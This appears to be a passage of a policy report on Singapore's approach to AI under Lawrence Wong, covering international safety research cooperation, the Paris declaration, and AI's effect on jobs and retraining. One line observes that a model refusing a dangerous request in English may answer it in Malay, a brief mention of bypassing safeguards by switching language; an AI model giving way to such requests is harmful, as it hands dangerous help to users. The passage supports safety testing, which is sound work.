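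They included people who seldom work on a document together. Fast Feed's *Singapore’s Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide* lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, along with academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on three areas of research. The first is assessing risk, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack. The second is building models that behave as their developers intend. The third is control, which includes monitoring a system in use and stopping it when it goes wrong.

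Rivals can cooperate on much of this without giving up their lead. A better test of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of biology would help both American and Chinese laboratories, and neither would have to reveal how it trains its models. Some safety research is harder to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced a new version of the Consensus. GovInsider reported that it had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including frontier developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups. The return of so many people suggests they found the first meeting worthwhile. But the Consensus does not require laboratories to fund the research it lists, publish the results or delay a model until the research is done, and scientists who help write the list do not commit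 their employers or governments to it.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute does some of the research itself. In late 2023, IMDA agreed to work with Britain's institute on tools for evaluating frontier models, according to GovInsider. In 2024, the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, Singapore's national institute. The institute belongs to an international network whose members have tested models together in several languages and have also tested AI agents.

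Singapore is well placed to test models in several languages because it has four official ones. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay. At a panel in February 2026, the moderator relayed a point from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, that evaluations need to suit different cultures and norms (transcript in Teo (2026), *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Joint tests can also show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. Any future treaty would depend on consistent results, because countries cannot verify a safety standard if they measure it differently.

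The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, when Singapore chaired the meeting of the region's digital ministers. Wong had announced the plan two months earlier. The guide is voluntary, like Singapore's own framework. This makes it easier for governments with very different laws and resources to accept, but it also lets companies anywhere in the region disregard it.

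### Between Washington and Beijing

Singapore's claim to be a useful go-between depends on good relations with both the United States and China. In the rally speech, Wong described the two as peers that compete fiercely while trying to avoid open conflict. He said neither can overpower the other or walk away, and he called trust one of Singapore's greatest strengths in such a world.

Singapore has moved closer to the United States on supply chains. In December 2025 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips. China is not part of it. Singapore has clear reasons to join, since it has a large chip industry and relies on American suppliers for its own AI plans.

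In November 2026 Wong also called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on AI. This is compatible with Pax Silica, because a country can secure its chip supply with one partner and work on AI applications or safety with another. The two would conflict if Washington asked its partners to limit what they share with Chinese companies. Wong already faces a similar problem in trade. At the rally he said that Singapore would not be a conduit for goods that evade American tariffs, but that a port handling cargo from all over the world could not trace every product's supply chain.

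Singapore will have more influence over the regional agenda in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN. As chair, it can raise AI safety with all 11 members and with the outside powers that meet them, including the United States and China. Wong could use the year to win regional support for his incident-reporting pilot, which would suit countries that use AI heavily but build few models. But ASEAN works by consensus, so the chair cannot impose rules on a reluctant member. Wong's published plans for the year are also mostly about the region's economy and unity. Devaraj reported that Wong also hopes to build links with Latin America and Africa.

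Singapore did not sign the Paris declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Singapore is on neither list, though the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

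Singapore's absence is surprising because the declaration contains much of what Wong had asked for. The signatories support common methods of evaluation and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help countries share information on serious incidents. Wong had proposed such a mechanism 12 days earlier. Five of the nine states had also signed the Call in September. The Paris signatories did promise strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, which would be awkward for Singapore because its AI standards are mostly voluntary. But the wording lets each authority choose the standards, so this promise alone is unlikely to have kept Singapore out.

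Singapore missed out on a declaration that frontier developers themselves signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

### Can a small state influence the countries that build frontier AI?

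Singapore has some advantages as a host. It is unlikely to build the largest models, as Wong told a New Zealand audience in May 2026, according to The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI* (2026). American and Chinese laboratories therefore have little reason to suspect that Singapore wants their secrets, and both have customers there.

Singapore can also speak for many other countries. It convenes the Forum of Small States, a UN group with about 108 members (Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*), more than half of the UN's membership. These countries will live with the consequences of frontier AI without having built it, and Balakrishnan argued in October that a few powerful states and technology companies must not monopolise the rules (Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). If a UN convention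 ever came to a vote in the General Assembly, the support of the forum's members would count.

But votes would not bind a power that refused to ratify the treaty. The United States and China can each decline to join and cite the other as the reason, a problem Wong and Balakrishnan have both described. Singapore has little leverage over either government, and its dependence on American chips makes it risky to press Washington hard. The researchers from both countries who came to Singapore in 2025 could agree on what to study, but they had no power to decide how fast their laboratories should develop AI.

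The sceptics are therefore right that Singapore cannot bring about limits on frontier development, and a deal would have to begin with Washington and Beijing. But Singapore's work could make a deal easier to reach and enforce. Negotiators would need tests that both sides trust, agreed definitions of a serious incident, and people on each side who already know one another. Singapore has made some progress on all three. It could do more by signing the Paris declaration and by requiring at home the independent evaluation that Wong has asked companies to accept.

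## What does Wong say AI will do to jobs, and what does he offer workers?

Wong expects AI to eliminate some jobs and change many others. He says the government, employers and unions will help workers who lose their jobs to retrain and find new ones, but he does not promise to save any particular job. Since 2023 he has spoken more openly about how severe the disruption could be.

### From no "jobless future" to protecting every worker

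At the launch of NAIS 2.0 in December 2023, Wong said that research, coding and writing had once seemed safe from disruption but no longer were. He expected AI to change job roles significantly but not to bring "a jobless future", and said the government would invest in adult education and training.

By August 2025, Wong was saying that some jobs would disappear. In *National Day Rally 2025*, Wong (2025) acknowledged the worry that AI could replace entire jobs and answered that his economic strategy was about "jobs, jobs, and jobs". His example was the port operator PSA, which retrained crane operators to supervise several cranes and vehicles remotely. He said this raised productivity and gave the operators safer, better-paid work. He did not say how many operators the port still needed. If one person can run several cranes, all the operators can keep a job only if the port handles far more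 cargo or finds other work for the rest.

In Singapore's Budget speech of February 2026, Wong said that "fear cannot be Singapore's response", because a country paralysed by uncertainty would fall behind. He promised that every Singaporean "willing to adapt and learn" would continue to secure a good job. Two weeks later, in the *Budget Debate Round-Up Speech*, he said that earlier waves of technology had created more jobs than they destroyed, but that "there is no economic law" that this will always happen. He still promised that Singapore would not have "jobless growth".

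Wong also explained why growth might not bring jobs. Singapore's fastest-growing companies are exporters, which must run with few workers to compete. Manufacturing has averaged about 20% of GDP over the past decade, but its share of employment fell from 14% in 2015 to about 12%. Manufacturing, finance, IT and professional services together employ only around 30% of workers. He therefore wants to raise pay and productivity in domestic services such as healthcare and education as well.

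In *PM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2026*, Wong (2026) said on 1 May that the government might not manage to save every job, "but we will protect every worker". He has worded the promise this way since. He recalled that when offices adopted spreadsheets in the 1990s, they needed fewer data entry clerks but more accountants and analysts. He admitted that AI is far more powerful than a spreadsheet. The government now plans to train accountants and lawyers in AI before other professionals.

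The May promise covers more people than the February one because it does not depend on a worker's willingness to learn. But it is vaguer, since "protect" could mean a new career or just a training allowance, while anyone can check whether a retrained worker has found a good job.

### Tripartism and retrenchment

Wong relies on tripartism, Singapore's practice of having government, employers and unions settle labour policy together. The main union body is the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC). Its secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, is also an MP from Wong's party. This makes cooperation easier but makes NTUC a less independent critic of the government.

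Inside companies, managers and unions use Company Training Committees to decide what skills a change will require and plan how workers will benefit. Wong's best example is Tan Tock Seng Hospital, where senior nurses could spend over an hour planning a duty roster. The healthcare union, nurses and IT experts built an AI tool that does it in 15 minutes. The nurses knew which shifts were unpopular and which colleagues had family commitments, so they could correct a design that a software firm might have got wrong. Wong plans to extend this approach sector by sector through a new Tripartite Jobs Council.

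Public money gives the unions some influence over companies. Devaraj reported that Wong said in October that unions administer government grants for enterprise transformation. Wong also said that firms using grants to build up their IT are expected to help their workers reskill. The Ministry of Finance's *Equipping Workers Throughout Life* lists an additional S$200 million for NTUC's training committee grant. The unions have the least influence over companies that can pay for their own AI, which include some of the largest employers.

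Wong accepts that companies may still lay people off. "We are not saying zero retrenchments", he said at the DBS conference on 12 October, according to AsiaOne. He asks companies to lay people off only as a last resort, and to pay benefits, give advance notice and tell the unions, so that the unions can help workers retrain and find jobs. In September he had also told businesses to plan for their workers while they transform their operations, not afterwards, as Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *Firms must plan for workers as they transform*.

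Employers are expected to do most of this, but the law does not require it. In 2025, an employer with at least ten staff had to notify the Ministry of Manpower within five working days of telling a worker about a retrenchment. Employers also had to give the notice stated in the contract or, if the contract stated none, the notice set by the Employment Act. But the Act set no amount of retrenchment pay, which depended on contracts and negotiation, and it did not require a company to try other options before retrenching workers. A firm could ignore Wong's request without breaking the law, though doing so could damage its reputation and its relations with the unions.

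### Training, AI tools and tax relief

The February Budget added AI measures to SkillsFuture, an existing system of training subsidies. The table lists the new measures and the older ones a displaced worker is most likely to use.

| Measure | Amount | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Premium AI tools | Six months free | Citizens aged 18 and above who attend a listed AI course |
| SkillsFuture Level-Up credit | S$4,000 | Aged 40 and above |
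| Allowance for full-time training | Up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months | Aged 40 and above; time off work to study |
| Allowance for part-time training | S$300 a month | Aged 40 and above; selected courses |
| Grant for redesigning jobs | Up to 70% of funding | For employers |
| Tax deduction for AI spending | 400% of up to S$50,000 a year | For firms; tax years 2027 and 2028 |

The free AI tools became available on 16 September, along with a list of over 200 courses (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). People who enrol and attend can choose from products that include ChatGPT Plus and Manus AI (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). Wong's reason for the offer was that many people use chatbots only as a better search engine and need practice with stronger models to do more.

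As a Budget measure, the government merged the body that handled training with the one that handled job matching to form the agency behind the courses, so that the people who recommend a course also know which employers are hiring. The SkillsFuture Singapore page *COS Highlights 2026* adds that around 200 more courses would join the Level-Up programme from late 2026.

The full-time allowance is the most valuable item for someone who has lost a job, because few people with a mortgage can study for months without an income. But it is only available from age 40, so most of the office workers whose entry-level tasks AI can do are too young to get it.

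The tax deduction lets a company that spends S$50,000 on AI subtract S$200,000 from its taxable income, which saves it S$34,000 at Singapore's 17% corporate rate. Wong did not make the deduction conditional on retraining workers, so a firm could claim it for software that replaces its staff. Requiring larger claimants to show a training plan would make the deduction consistent with what he says about grants.

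### Taxi and private-hire drivers

Wong's main example of how to manage job losses concerns drivers whom self-driving vehicles may replace. At the National Day Rally in August 2026, he acknowledged that driving is their livelihood and promised not to let adoption "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support" them. He said he was confident because Singapore had helped drivers through the shift to ride-hailing apps, and they ended up with more flexibility and new ways to earn.

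Ride-hailing is a weak precedent for self-driving taxis because the apps changed how drivers found passengers, but every car still needed a driver. Self-driving taxis don't need drivers, so the government has to help people leave the occupation.

The age of the workforce helps Wong's case more. Two-thirds of taxi drivers are 60 or older, and if the rollout is gradual, many will retire before a vehicle replaces them. Those who want or need to keep working will be harder to help. At the 2025 rally, Wong praised a 41-year-old former private-hire driver who had trained in data engineering and found a job at a university. But a 63-year-old driver has less time to benefit from a diploma, and employers may prefer someone younger.

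The usual retrenchment practices will not help much either, since taxi and private-hire drivers generally work for themselves and have no employer to give them notice or pay benefits. Some training has started outside government. Koh (2026) reports in *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers* that around 50 female drivers and delivery riders, a tiny share of the people at risk, attended the first workshop of a two-year programme by OpenAI and the ride-hailing company Grab.

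Still, the government is better able to keep its promise to drivers than to most workers, because it decides how many self-driving vehicles may operate and where. It could, for example, approve a larger fleet only after most of the drivers affected by the previous expansion had found other work or retired. Wong has not set such a threshold, so drivers cannot tell when self-driving vehicles are being adopted faster than workers are being retrained.

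### The "harder road"

At the DBS conference, the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, asked Wong whether protecting every worker meant adopting AI more slowly. Wong agreed that Singapore had chosen the harder approach but thought it more sustainable, because mass unemployment would cause a strong backlash against technology. *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) paraphrases him as imagining AI spreading at scale over "a decade or so", which would give workers time to reskill and find new jobs.

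Wong's promise would be much easier to keep if the transition took a decade, but he has little control over the pace. In May he said that jobs would change faster than ever before, and in February he named deploying AI "at speed" as one of Singapore's advantages. Exporters that wait while foreign rivals automate may lose business and then have to cut jobs anyway. The government can slow adoption in the areas it licenses. Elsewhere, it would be safer to prepare for a transition of three or four years, though it could take longer.

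Wong also said students must still learn basics such as maths and algebra, because employers want people who know how to use AI and can also think on their feet and exercise good judgement. He had worried about this in 2025, when a teacher told him that students' essays had improved almost overnight because they were using ChatGPT. The teacher had the class criticise the AI essays and improve on them, which Wong preferred to a ban.

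Wong thought the workplace would need a bigger adjustment. New employees often do the routine work that AI can now take over, and they learn things from it that are hard to teach. A junior lawyer who checks hundreds of contracts, for instance, gradually learns what a bad one looks like. CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026) quotes Wong's warning that firms should be "careful not to automate away the learning".

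Wong proposes working with employers and unions so that companies pay attention to training. This may not be enough, because training juniors costs a firm money now, and a competitor can hire them once they are experienced. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, even though all of them will need senior staff in ten years. Paying firms to hire and train beginners would address this problem more directly than urging them to do so.

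### Evidence so far

In February, Wong said the evidence did not point to widespread displacement. Nearly 91% of employees were in permanent jobs, a record, and there were more vacancies than jobseekers. Over 40% of the vacancies were entry-level posts for professionals, managers, executives and technicians, which he took as a sign of healthy demand for young graduates.

These figures suggest that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment in Singapore. They are less informative about graduates, since advertised jobs may go unfilled and even entry-level ones may require two years' experience. Wong gave no figures in that passage for retrenchments or how many graduates had found work. The figures also predate most of the AI agents he discussed later that year.

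More than 600,000 people used SkillsFuture support in 2025, and over 60,000 people aged 40 and above had benefited from Level-Up courses since 2024, according to the Singapore Budget's *D. Build A Resilient And Skilled Workforce*. Wong told Parliament that outcomes in people's lives are what matter, but enrolment figures do not measure them. Testing his promise would require the government to publish how many retrenched workers found jobs within six months, how their new pay compared with their old pay, and whether people who had retrained did better than those who had not.

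Pritam Singh of the opposition Workers' Party made a similar demand two days before Wong's closing speech. He asked for a detailed public "report card" on every jobs scheme, and said that workers often earn new certificates but still struggle to find jobs (Singh, 2026, *Taking care of our own (Budget 2026)*). He also wanted clear standards before the government paid out AI subsidies. He said some businesses had invented employees to qualify for money under an earlier productivity scheme. The current tax scheme's cash option has a similar weak point, because firms qualify partly by having at least three local full-time employees for six months, according to INTHEBLACK's *Singapore Budget 2026*.

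Wong accepted much of the concern about jobs. He listed the risks that MPs had raised, including fewer entry-level jobs, less training and older workers who cannot get back into work, and said the government would act early to prevent them. He said the National AI Council would coordinate changes in industry with training for workers. He left questions about particular programmes to the ministries' own debates, and in his remarks on AI he did not take up Singh's request for a report card. The request is reasonable, and granting it would help Wong too if the schemes work as well as he believes.

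Some members of the public also have doubts. AsiaOne's *Nearly 5 in 10 uncertain that workers will be protected* (2026) reports a poll of 1,258 people between 25 August and 7 September, just after the rally. It found that 47% were only slightly confident, or not confident at all, that the government could protect workers and manage job disruption from new technologies. AsiaOne polled its own audience, so the result may not represent Singaporeans as a whole. People earning at least S$8,000 a month were more doubtful than average. This fits Wong's view in 2023 that knowledge work was no longer safe, though the poll did not establish why they were more doubtful.

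### "No boom is forever"

Singapore's good employment figures come from a period of strong growth. At the Forbes conference on 8 October, Wong attributed growth of 5% a year partly to firms such as Micron and GlobalFoundries, whose Singapore-made chips are in demand because of the AI boom. Logistics and professional services had also benefited. But in Devaraj's paraphrase, Wong warned that no boom lasts forever and said Singapore should use this one to build new skills and create better jobs.

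The warning matters for his promise to workers because retraining only helps if someone is hiring. In a boom, a laid-off bookkeeper can take a course and choose among several vacancies. If demand for AI chips fell sharply, factories and the firms that serve them would cut jobs while companies elsewhere automated to save money. Many retrained people would then compete for few jobs.

Singapore could afford to help workers. Singh put the government's surplus at S$15 billion for the 2025 financial year and said the government expected another S$8 billion in 2026. In a slump, some of that money would do more good as temporary wage subsidies for firms that hire retrained workers than as further course credits.
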